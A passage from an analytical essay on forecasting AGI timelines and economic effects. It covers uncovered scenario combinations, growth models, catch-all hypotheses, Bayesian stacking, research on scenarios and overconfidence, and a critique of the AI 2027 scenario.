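GO-Science gives its scenarios no probabilities. It separates risk from uncertainty, a distinction the economist Frank Knight made famous in 1921, and holds that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve uncertainty. Writers on deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the odds, add that such probabilities are spuriously precise. A figure of 18.5 per cent, for example, looks like a measurement but may be based entirely on guesses.

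Assigning probabilities to GO-Science's scenarios would be awkward in any case. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another, so they are not mutually exclusive and their five probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so even a correct probability would apply only to a world in which the government did nothing. Karger and colleagues avoided the overlap by asking which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match for 2030. This produces a single answer but puts quite different futures under one label.

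Forecasters reply that people who refuse to state probabilities still use them. A department with money for one programme has to decide which futures to prepare for, and a reader given five scenarios without weights may treat them as equally likely. If probabilities are stated, others can at least challenge them, and later score them. Stated probabilities can also show that an unlikely case deserves attention. Karger and colleagues call the 14 per cent chance of rapid progress "far from negligible", because small adjustments to present policies might be enough if progress is slow but could fail badly if it is rapid.

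The complaint about precision is fair when a forecaster gives a single figure, but much weaker when they give a range. In the first worked example, a forecaster who was unsure whether continued progress was 50 or 90 per cent likely, and kept the other numbers, would get a total between 13 and 24 per cent. That range is wide, but it excludes 2 per cent and 60 per cent, which might call for different policies.

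Giving a range for the overall probability of an outcome is less useful when the case without a model is likely. If that case had a 60 per cent chance, the range would span 60 percentage points. A planner might then do better to look for a policy that works tolerably in every case, which requires no probabilities. Where most of the probability lies in cases with usable models, it makes sense to state the probability of each case and publish these probabilities separately from the forecasts, so that a reader who rejects them can still use the models.

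## What should be done about combinations that no model covers?

Forecasters can identify the combinations that no model covers only if they have listed every combination, and published tables often list just a few. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues trace disagreements about AGI to three questions. The first is whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data. The second is whether AGI would transform the economy quickly or slowly. The third is whether AI's abilities, after reaching human level, would improve gradually, improve rapidly, or run into persistent bottlenecks. The possible answers make 12 combinations (2 × 2 × 3), but the review's summary table has four rows.

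| Row | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Present methods suffice | Rapid | Rapid | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Targeted innovations needed | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | New paradigm needed | Not stated | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow | May run ahead of the economy | 2040s or later, for the economy |

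The next table places these rows among the 12 combinations. A row appears wherever it is compatible with the combination.

| Capability and takeoff | Rapid diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice, rapid takeoff | Scaling maximalist | Economic sceptic |
| Present methods suffice, gradual takeoff | No row | Economic sceptic |
| Present methods suffice, persistent bottlenecks | No row | Economic sceptic |
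| Present methods fall short, rapid takeoff | Sceptical end | Sceptical end |
| Present methods fall short, gradual takeoff | Nearer end, sceptical end | Nearer end, sceptical end |
| Present methods fall short, persistent bottlenecks | Sceptical end | Sceptical end |

This placement is generous, because the sceptical end fills six cells only by leaving both diffusion and takeoff open, and no row mentions persistent bottlenecks. Even so, two combinations have no row. In both, present methods reach AGI and the economy adopts it quickly, but there is no rapid takeoff. Only the economic sceptic's row gives advice on labour policy, which is to react to effects as they appear. That could be too slow if firms replaced workers within a few years.

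Sarma and colleagues offer the rows as "idealized points along a spectrum", not as a complete list, and elsewhere in the review they describe how gradual takeoff with rapid diffusion could transform the economy. The number 12 also depends partly on how the questions are grouped. The capability crux merges two questions, whether scaling will keep improving AI and whether those improvements will add up to AGI, and the nearer-end row combines a yes to one with a no to the other. Separating the two questions would give 24 combinations.

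An existing model may still apply to a combination that has no row. For example, the extreme setting that Korinek and colleagues use partly describes an economy that quickly adopts very capable AI without a takeoff. The economic sceptic has a row, but existing models cover only parts of it.

### Fast in the laboratory, slow in the economy

AI might improve very rapidly inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. Sarma and colleagues report that some people find this case particularly worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until a company decided to release it. The case also makes the word "takeoff" ambiguous. It would be a fast takeoff by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's measure, which is the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, but might not be a takeoff at all by the AI researcher Paul Christiano's, which is how quickly the economy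 doubles.

Forecasters have a feedback model for AI's development inside the laboratory and a diffusion model for its spread outside. But running the two separately assumes that neither process affects the other.

Money connects progress in the laboratory to adoption. Laboratories buy chips with revenue from users and with money from investors who expect revenue later, and slow adoption threatens both. If research can't do without experiments, the supply of chips limits how fast software improves in the long run. With the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from the feedback models at 1.2, software improves by a factor of 2.3 each year if the supply of chips doubles every year. If weak revenue cuts the growth in chips to 20 per cent a year, software improves by only 24 per cent a year, and progress in the laboratory is no longer fast. A feedback model that takes the supply of chips as given leaves out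 this effect.

Progress in AI capabilities can also affect how quickly AI is adopted. Adoption rates from electricity describe a technology that could not help with its own installation. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that a very capable AI could adapt itself to each organisation and solve many of the problems that slow its adoption. If they are right, faster progress at the laboratories makes slow diffusion less likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

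Neither model describes what a company or government would do if it alone had access to far better AI than anyone else. The MTAIR diagram includes such an advantage but has no equations for how its owner would behave. Economic statistics would give little warning, either. The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking figures such as the share of income that goes to owners of capital for signs of an approaching explosion. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the review of growth models, told Epoch AI that these figures would lag badly if software exploded first and affected the economy only later.

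### Models used outside their range

Nobody has built a model that joins fast progress in laboratories with slow adoption, so that combination is a gap. A combination can also be assigned a model that works well under past conditions but has little support under the conditions in question. This problem is harder to notice because the combination appears to be covered.

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the economist Clancy and the Epoch AI researcher Besiroglu discuss whether AI able to do most human work would bring explosive growth. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. Besiroglu thought it 65 per cent likely, and Clancy 10 to 20 per cent.

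Clancy's doubts are partly about the models. Economists have to simplify, and they look for simplifications that don't affect the result. But a simplification that was harmless under the conditions a model was meant to explain may matter a great deal under others. Growth of 20 per cent a year would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into ten, and Clancy isn't sure that growth models can be trusted so far from experience.

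Besiroglu replied that such accelerations have precedents. Growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with industrialisation, and several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. Clancy answered that economists don't usually attribute any of these episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. Besiroglu's precedents are good evidence against dismissing explosive growth as absurd, but they are weak evidence that a particular equation will hold, because none of them involved an economy in which machines did nearly all the thinking.

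Trammell's more specific complaint, in the same interview with Epoch AI, was that the growth model most writers on AI use, which comes from Charles Jones, sets no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. In that model, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this must be wrong, because engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, however many of them there are.

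That seems to make the model too optimistic, but Trammell thinks it could also be too pessimistic. Research is hard to divide among people because they share knowledge slowly, but a single large AI might hold a whole project in mind, so AI could remove the missing limit. Trammell concluded that the model "doesn't even work well as a bound", though it is useful to anyone who doesn't extrapolate too far. The interviewer, Epoch's Anson Ho, pointed out that forecasting AI almost always requires extrapolating far.

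A model's parameters can also depend on the period the data come from. Michael Kremer's estimates for the very long run suggest that growth rose in proportion to population, so ideas did not get harder to find. Estimates for the past century suggest that research effort has to grow three times as fast as productivity. Raising productivity growth from 2 to 20 per cent a year would therefore take a single tenfold increase in the number of researchers on the long-run estimates, but 60 per cent growth in research effort every year on the modern ones. Trammell thinks the two periods are hard to compare, because early growth mostly meant more people, while modern growth means new and better goods.

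The same problem affects models that count the tasks AI can do. Trammell gives the example of someone who has to explain an argument in an email and then discuss it on a call. If AI can write the email, a simple task model predicts that the person's output will double. But someone who hasn't written the email is less prepared for the call, so they may choose to keep writing it themselves, and their output won't change. Once AI can also handle the call, the whole gain arrives at once. A task model could therefore predict effects that come earlier and more gradually than they really would.

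### Assumptions nobody has thought of

A table has no cell for an assumption that nobody has questioned, such as the oil planner's assumption that demand would not respond to price. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that science has the same problem. In his argument, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when the evidence equally supported a very different one that had not occurred to them. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, for example, also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too.

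Stanford concedes that history provides only fallible evidence for this. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that history doesn't show current scientific theories are likely to have plausible unconceived rivals. That objection is stronger for physics than for AI forecasting. Scientists have tested modern mechanics for centuries, while models of AI takeoff are a few years old, and their builders have already found important omissions. The group behind AI 2027 had to add diminishing returns to its model within a year.

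Clancy and Besiroglu have a similar disagreement about bottlenecks. Clancy lists many things that could slow AI down, from licensing laws to the time crops take to grow, and expects there are many more that only specialists would know about. Besiroglu replies that anyone who thinks a scarce resource will prevent rapid growth should show that the economy needs that resource, that nothing can replace it, and that nobody could increase its supply tenfold. Nobody can show this for a bottleneck that nobody has thought of yet.

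Besiroglu's test is fair for rare metals, but Clancy is right that a complicated economy probably contains obstacles that nobody has listed, as well as unlisted ways round them. Trammell's example of parallel research shows that a neglected factor can speed up growth as well as slow it down. Not knowing what has been left out is therefore a better reason to widen a forecast than to lower it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

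In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that any list of hypotheses include a "catch-all", the hypothesis that all the others are false. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) show why one might need it in *New Theory about Old Evidence*.

A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, and all five are positive. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. If the inspector thought the two equally likely beforehand, the chance that the kitchen is careful is now about 3 in 10 million. The inspector seems to have excellent grounds for closing the restaurant.

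But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only once in about 3,000 visits. The inspector therefore wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would guarantee five positive results. If contamination was as likely beforehand as a careless kitchen, it is now more than 3,000 times as likely. A hypothesis can be far more likely than the others on a list and still be a poor explanation. The inspector had reason to suspect this because the evidence was improbable under every hypothesis on the list.

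The difficulty is to put the catch-all into a calculation. If $E$ is the evidence, $H_i$ a listed hypothesis and $C$ the catch-all, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E\mid H_j)\,P(H_j)+P(E\mid C)\,P(C)}.$$

Nobody knows $P(E\mid C)$, because "something else" implies nothing about test strips or any other evidence. The probability of every hypothesis on the list therefore depends on an unknown number. Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea by calculating all other probabilities conditional on the truth being on the list, which removes the last term.

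When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, they assign it a probability as if it had been there from the start, update it on the old evidence, and scale the others down in proportion. For example, if three hypotheses have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and a new one ends up with 10 per cent, the original three fall to 45, 27 and 18 per cent.

Philosophers call this kind of change "awareness growth". Scaling everything down equally doesn't suit every instance of it. Suppose a forecaster has two cases, strong feedback and weak feedback, and assigns companies to the weak case if they publish no signs of acceleration. The forecaster then realises that a company could keep strong feedback secret. The probability of this new case should come mostly from the weak case, because the forecaster had been counting such companies there by mistake. Wenmackers and Romeijn say they cover only one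 type of theory change.

They also accept a larger limitation, which is that people can use the method to decide what to believe only if the truth is on their list. A minister who asks how likely a catastrophe is will probably want more than that. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* adds the technical objection that the proposal loses a guarantee of standard Bayesian methods, under which someone with enough data will converge on the true hypothesis if it is on the list. The paper offers a repaired version that keeps a form of this guarantee.

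### When the true model is not on the list

Statisticians have a similar problem when they combine models. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) explains three terms that Bernardo and Smith introduced in 1994. In an M-closed problem, one of the listed models is true, but nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true model exists but is not on the list, and the statistician uses simpler models because they are easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, the true model is not on the list and the statistician cannot write it down, perhaps because doing so is too difficult or there is no time.

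*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) calls a problem M-open only if nobody can conceptualise the true process, but notes that statisticians don't entirely agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open. On that definition, the case of fast laboratories and slow adoption may be M-complete, since people can describe how it might work, while an assumption nobody has thought of makes a problem M-open. Yao's definition could make both M-open.

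Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by how well they predicted the data, treats every problem as M-closed, meaning that the true model is among the candidates. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that the usual software makes this assumption by default. If the assumption is false, more data can make the forecast worse.

Suppose an event happens in half of all years. Model A gives it a 30 per cent chance each year and model B gives it 69 per cent. Both are badly wrong, but B is very slightly closer. After 1,000 years with 500 events, model averaging favours B by about 10,000 to 1 and forecasts 69 per cent with great confidence. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that averaging in such cases ends up selecting the single closest model.

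Stacking is a method that doesn't assume that any model is true. It chooses the weights $w_k$ that would have made the combined forecast most accurate:

$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k).$$

Here $y_i$ is one past outcome, which each model $M_k$ predicts from all the other outcomes, $y_{-i}$. In the example, stacking gives B a weight of 51 per cent and A 49 per cent, so it correctly forecasts 50 per cent.

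Stacking needs many past outcomes, and no transition to AGI has happened yet. It could help with frequent events, such as quarterly adoption figures or the scores of new AI systems. It can only mix the models it has, so if A forecast 60 per cent instead of 30, no mixture of the two could give a forecast as low as 50.

### Reserving probability for "none of these"

A forecaster who wants an overall figure can keep back some probability, say 10 per cent, for futures outside the table. This at least stops the listed cases from adding up to 100 per cent. It also guards against concluding that the last remaining hypothesis must be true once the others have been ruled out. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* models this reasoning with a catch-all for unlisted possibilities. Suppose four cases and the catch-all each have a 20 per cent chance, and evidence rules out three of the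 cases without favouring either of the other two possibilities. The surviving case then has a 50 per cent chance rather than 100.

But there is no good way to choose the size of the reserve. The philosopher John Earman also worried that as people "shave off" probability for new theories, less is left for later ones, however good they are. If the reserve starts at 10 per cent and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first three get 5, 2.5 and 1.25 per cent. The forecaster can increase the reserve, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine when or by how much.

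As a rough rule, the inspector's experience suggests increasing the reserve when something happens that was unlikely under every listed model. For example, OpenAI published figures in November 2026, and METR calculated from them that the company's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February as in earlier years. A forecaster whose only models were steady scaling and a plateau should have taken this as a sign that the list was too short.

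### Bounding the answer

For an unmodelled case, a forecaster can also give a range. A range of 0 to 100 per cent cannot be wrong but is often too wide to be useful, and a narrower one requires some theory.

Take the extra output from AI in the case of fast laboratories and slow adoption. Suppose firms use AI for tasks that account for at most 5 per cent of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, even infinitely productive AI would raise output by no more than about 11 per cent, assuming that the workers it frees are just as useful elsewhere:

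$$(1-0.05)^{-\frac{1}{1-0.5}}\approx1.11.$$

This bound is useful because the forecaster can apply it without knowing how capable the laboratory's system is. But it covers only output from ordinary use, not what the laboratory might do with the system itself.

Bounds also fail if the theory behind them is wrong, as Trammell argued about the Jones model. Using the two neighbouring cells as bounds is even riskier. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent when progress and adoption are both fast, and 4 per cent when both are slow, the chance with fast progress and slow adoption need not lie between the two. It could be above 10 per cent because nobody outside the laboratory sees the danger, or below 4 per cent because few important systems depend on AI.

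### Borrowing the nearest model

Most forecasters borrow a model from another case, often without saying so, as when they apply electricity's adoption rates to AI. A forecaster who admits to borrowing can state where the model comes from, which feature of the new case it lacks, and what would make it fail. If laboratories advance quickly but firms adopt AI slowly, a model of how earlier technologies spread is sensible for the first few years, as long as the AI that firms can buy resembles today's. It becomes much less reliable once firms can buy systems that manage their own installation.

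It is hard to decide which model is nearest. Clancy compares AI with electricity and computers, which left American growth at about 2 per cent a year. Besiroglu compares it with a growing population, because AI could supply both workers and researchers. Each comparison leads to a model that supports its author's forecast. The warning is also easily lost, because a ministry that receives a figure of 3 per cent growth with a paragraph of reservations may well pass on only the figure.

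### Building a new model

Only a new model can fill the gap. To cover the combination of fast progress in laboratories and slow adoption, it would have to distinguish the AI inside laboratories from the AI in use outside them. It would also have to specify when companies release a system, how the quality of released systems affects adoption, and how long investors will pay for chips without much revenue. Economists have studied some of these questions for other technologies, so modellers could build on that work.

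Building models can also reveal hidden assumptions. Trammell calls economic theory "primarily a destructive project", meaning that it is most useful for showing that something people thought inevitable might not happen. Many people assume that full automation would show up as very fast GDP growth. In Trammell's counterexample, each new good is at first too expensive to account for much spending, then accounts for more, and finally gets so cheap that it accounts for little again. If increasingly complex goods kept arriving, measured growth could stay modest for a while even as the output of older goods exploded. Trammell thinks it would be strange if this kept growth near today's rate indefinitely, but the example gives forecasters a reason to ask whether GDP statistics would register full automation.

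The objection to building a new model is that it may have nothing to support it. GATE fills a gap by assuming that some amount of computing power would automate everything, then interpolating between that point and the present. Trammell said the interpolation "just seems totally made up", and Ho, whose own organisation published GATE, agreed that it was "pretty made up" but asked what else one could do. Filling a gap this way can make the problem harder to notice, because a model used outside its range is easier to miss than an empty cell.

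Modellers also tend to build models where data already exist. Trammell notes that the first modern model of automation by tasks appeared in 1998, about a year after the American government published a database of the tasks in each occupation. He suspects that economists would have divided work up differently if they had had different data. Few modellers are likely to study how secret progress in a laboratory relates to adoption outside it, because companies keep most of the relevant data to themselves.

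Trammell expects AI to start taking over whole tasks and then whole categories of working time, so forecasters will be able to extrapolate from what it has already automated instead of guessing at an end point. METR's measurements of task length are an early example of such data. This would partly answer Ho's question by providing evidence for a new model within a few years, unless AI goes from automating almost nothing to almost everything too quickly for anyone to collect the data.

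## Does considering several scenarios make forecasters less overconfident?

Until somebody builds the missing models, forecasters will fill many cells of a table by judgement, and people usually trust their own judgement too much. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) note that when people give a range they are 90 per cent sure of, it contains the true value only about half the time. They asked IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the students' university, and found the experts on each subject about as overconfident as the novices.

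Planners and consultants have long recommended scenarios as a remedy for overconfidence, reasoning that someone who has imagined several futures will find it harder to be sure of one. But a scenario can also make an unlikely future seem likely if it is a good story.

### Why a detailed story persuades

Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A).$$

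In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed how readily people break this rule. They described an imaginary woman, Linda, as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

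Some students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". To discourage that reading, the experimenters asked 119 others to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, and 82 per cent still rated the longer one higher. The error rate fell to 56 per cent when the question offered a bet instead of asking about probability, and only 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. Expertise in the subject did not give similar protection. When 103 doctors ranked how likely a patient was to have various symptoms, they made the error 91 per cent of the time on average.

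Professional forecasters also judged events more likely when a question added detail. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average answers were 0.14 and 0.47 per cent, so the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone. They also rated a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption as more likely when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

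Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The second group's higher estimate could have been sensible if its version described a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. Single stories would still be risky in that case, because forecasters would be neglecting possibilities until somebody mentioned them. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both. If an invasion had a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a break 40 per cent of the time, the chance of both would be only 0.4 per cent, but thinking about the 40 per cent raises people's estimates. In a table of cases, the same mistake would be to confuse the forecast within a cell with the cell's contribution to the total.

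Stories also make plans seem more likely to succeed, because a planner can describe every step convincingly, while the chance of failure is spread across many different mishaps that each look unlikely.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking students to explain the win as well made no further difference. In the second experiment, with 93 students, imagining a good season for a college football team made students more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but did not affect their forecasts of its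 record.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that people grow more confident in any hypothesis they have treated as true for a while, because they interpret the evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. This is a problem for conditional scenario modelling, because every conditional forecast begins by supposing that its condition holds. Someone who spends a week working out the consequences of fast AI progress may come to think fast progress more likely without having learnt anything about whether it will happen.

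### Adding more scenarios

If imagining one future makes it seem more likely, imagining a rival future might counteract that effect. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment by Anderson that gave some support to this idea. Participants looked at data on firefighters, and some explained why those who liked taking risks did better, or worse, at the job. They then learnt that the data were invented. People who had written one explanation continued to believe in the relationship more than people who had written none. Those who also explained the opposite relationship were less biased, though they still leaned towards their first explanation.

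Schoemaker (1993) tested scenario planning with business students, who chose strategic issues, gave ranges for quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and widened those ranges after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, apparently found the reverse. They gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast quantities such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario raised people's confidence in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios raised it at least as much as reading one.

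Experiments on how scenarios affect confidence have had conflicting results. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noticed that confidence fell when people wrote their own scenarios and rose when a researcher supplied them. This may be because people find their own alternatives more plausible.

Writing a scenario is not enough, though, as Newby-Clark and colleagues' own experiments show. In the first, each student wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story of how they would finish a piece of coursework. The "realistic" stories looked much like the best-case ones. Students who wrote worst-case stories judged them implausible and then predicted much the same finishing date as everyone else. The researchers obtained finishing times for 75 students, none of whom had expected to miss the deadline, and 15 of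 them missed it. In a later experiment, people took pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting when somebody else would finish. If that carries over to AI, outsiders should be better than a company's own staff at judging stories about how the company's plans might fail.

All these participants were students or members of the public, and the problems were small. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied working planners. They ran workshops at American transport agencies, where experts from freight companies, government and elsewhere judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario. In the afternoon, they discussed how the proposals had fared in all three or four scenarios.

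Many experts changed their minds during the scenario workshops, but on the whole they were as confident afterwards as before. At a state transport department, experts changed 55 per cent of 343 judgements, and the number they called "highly certain" fell from 158 to 157. At an ocean port, they changed almost 70 per cent of 285 judgements, and average confidence rose from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. The workshops had no comparison group, because the agencies wanted everybody's advice. Nobody will know for decades whether the recommendations were right, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the experts were overconfident to begin with.

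| | Who wrote the scenarios | What the researchers measured | Effect of the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | The participants | Width of the range around a forecast | Wider |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | The researchers | Stated confidence in a forecast | Higher |
| Newby-Clark and colleagues | The participants | Predicted finishing date | None from worst-case scenarios |
| Phadnis and colleagues | The researchers | Confidence in a recommendation | No overall change |

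Phadnis and colleagues suggest two more reasons why the results in the first two rows conflict. Schoemaker had no comparison group, and the business students knew more about their subjects than Kuhn and Sniezek's participants did about theirs. But the difference in the third column probably explains as much as either of these. A planner who goes from "between 2 and 4 per cent, I think" to "between 1 and 6 per cent, I'm sure" has widened the range and become more confident. Kuhn and Sniezek separated confidence from uncertainty for this reason, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were. The two results may therefore be compatible.

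A wider range is an improvement only if it captures actual outcomes that the narrower range would have missed. Newby-Clark and colleagues list Schoemaker's among the experiments in which scenarios made no difference to accuracy. In other experiments, scenarios improved accuracy or reduced it.

Seeing one scenario can also distort forecasts for another. In two experiments, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* asked people to forecast product demand and a stock index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite scenario, even though it had no bearing on what would happen if the assumed one came true. Someone who fills in a table of cases by judgement sees the neighbouring cells, and may exaggerate the differences between them.

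Litchfield and Fan gave people a vague management problem about theft by staff at a burger chain. Those who wrote several explanations were more careful in some ways, such as being more willing to gather information before acting. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they needed no more data. A forecaster who has chosen a model for every combination of assumptions might feel the same way.

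The literature on scenario planning is large enough that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of its reviews in 2023, but little of it tests the method. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. They also mention a field study in which firms that used scenarios grew faster and made more profit, though successful firms may have had more time and money for scenarios. In 2004 Schoemaker, by then one of the most cited writers in the field, called the evidence that scenario planning is useful "anecdotal". In late 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues still described the evidence that it counters tunnel vision and anchoring as mixed.

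### When the cases add up to more than 100 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises with political specialists and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The specialists imagined in detail how a country might develop in different directions, such as Canada holding together or breaking up. They then gave probabilities to a set of futures that covered every possibility without overlapping. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but after the exercise they added up to more, because imagining each future had made it seem more likely without making the others seem less likely.

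The effect was stronger among the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) calls the chapter a fascinating exception to the book's case for open-mindedness.

Considering several scenarios is harder than it looks. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that AI progress continues until 2035 and a 30 per cent chance that it stalls. The forecaster then considers separate ways it could stall, and gives a chip shortage 20 per cent, a data shortage 15, regulation 15 and war 10. These add up to 60 per cent, which brings the total for continuing and stalling to 130. Dividing every probability by 1.3 brings the total back to 100, but lowers the chance of continued progress from 70 to 54 per cent.

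That could be a real correction if the forecaster had been neglecting ways progress might stall. But splitting continued progress into several stories would have raised its share instead. Making the probabilities add up to 100 per cent removes the contradiction, but the answer still depends on how finely the forecaster divided each case. It helps to divide the cases before thinking about their probabilities, and to check whether merging two of them changes their combined probability.

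Researchers have tested the rule on simpler questions. Haran asked people to divide 100 per cent among intervals that covered every possible answer. Hu and Simmons (2019) give an example: 8 per cent for 41–50, 23 per cent for 51–60, 48 per cent for 61–70 and 21 per cent for 71–80. This response implies a 92 per cent chance that the answer is between 51 and 80. In Haran's experiments, ranges derived in this way contained the correct answer more often than ranges people gave directly.

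Hu and Simmons doubted that spreading probability over every outcome made people less overconfident in general, and tested it with predictions about things like sports results and other people's preferences. It usually made people more confident in their best guess, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The method seems to be a good way to get a range from somebody, but poor at making them doubt their favourite answer.

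The most encouraging result comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped lead. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that participants received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training covered assumptions, drivers of change, and best and worst cases, but it also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 per cent. Collins calls the project's training a rare success in teaching people to overcome their biases. Because the scenario course taught both scenario development and the rule about probabilities, we cannot tell which of them helped.

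Hardly any of this research concerns AI. The closest AI work is Rayhawk and colleagues' report on the users of The Uncertain Future, which suggests that splitting a forecast into parts can make people less confident in the scenario they favour. Nobody can yet check whether this made their forecasts more accurate, because the dates they were forecasting have not arrived.

### AI 2027 as a single story

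Several of these effects also appear outside the laboratory, in the history of *AI 2027*, the best-known detailed scenario about AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the roles of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. According to the plot summary in the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year. One branch ends in an AI takeover and the other in "utopia (sort of)".

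Some readers took AI 2027 as the authors intended. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions, and added that nobody has a crystal ball. Others took 2027 as the predicted date, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. The misreading was easy to make because the year is in the title and the introduction gives predictive accuracy as the goal.

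The most likely year can be quite unlikely. These invented probabilities for the arrival of AGI have the shape that the note describes:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 50%, spread over many years |

No year is more likely than 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and a story set in 2027 has an 85 per cent chance of getting the year wrong. Readers who read only the story and skipped the supplements could therefore easily become more confident than the forecasters themselves were.

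Critics also attacked the models behind the story. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected to the steepening curve for task length, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. On such a curve, the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. If AI starts with tasks that take a person an hour, and the first doubling takes seven months, it reaches tasks that take a working month after about 38 months. If it starts with tasks that take one second, it gets there after about 61 months. The weaker start therefore delays AI by less than two years, whereas it would delay it by almost seven if every doubling took seven months.

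The AI Futures Project has since replaced its models. Nothing in the plot showed that the story's timing depended on a disputed curve, so a reader could find the story entirely convincing without knowing this.

It is too early to judge the main forecasts, which put the automation of coding in early 2027 and the explosion late that year. The opening, which describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable, has held up well, but it looked only a few months ahead. The acceleration of research is a harder test. In the story, AI makes a fictional leading company's software progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is similar, at perhaps two to three times the earlier pace, but it uses a different baseline and the cause is disputed. Still, events in 2026 have been closer to the story than many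 of its critics expected, even though its authors moved their own dates back in 2025.

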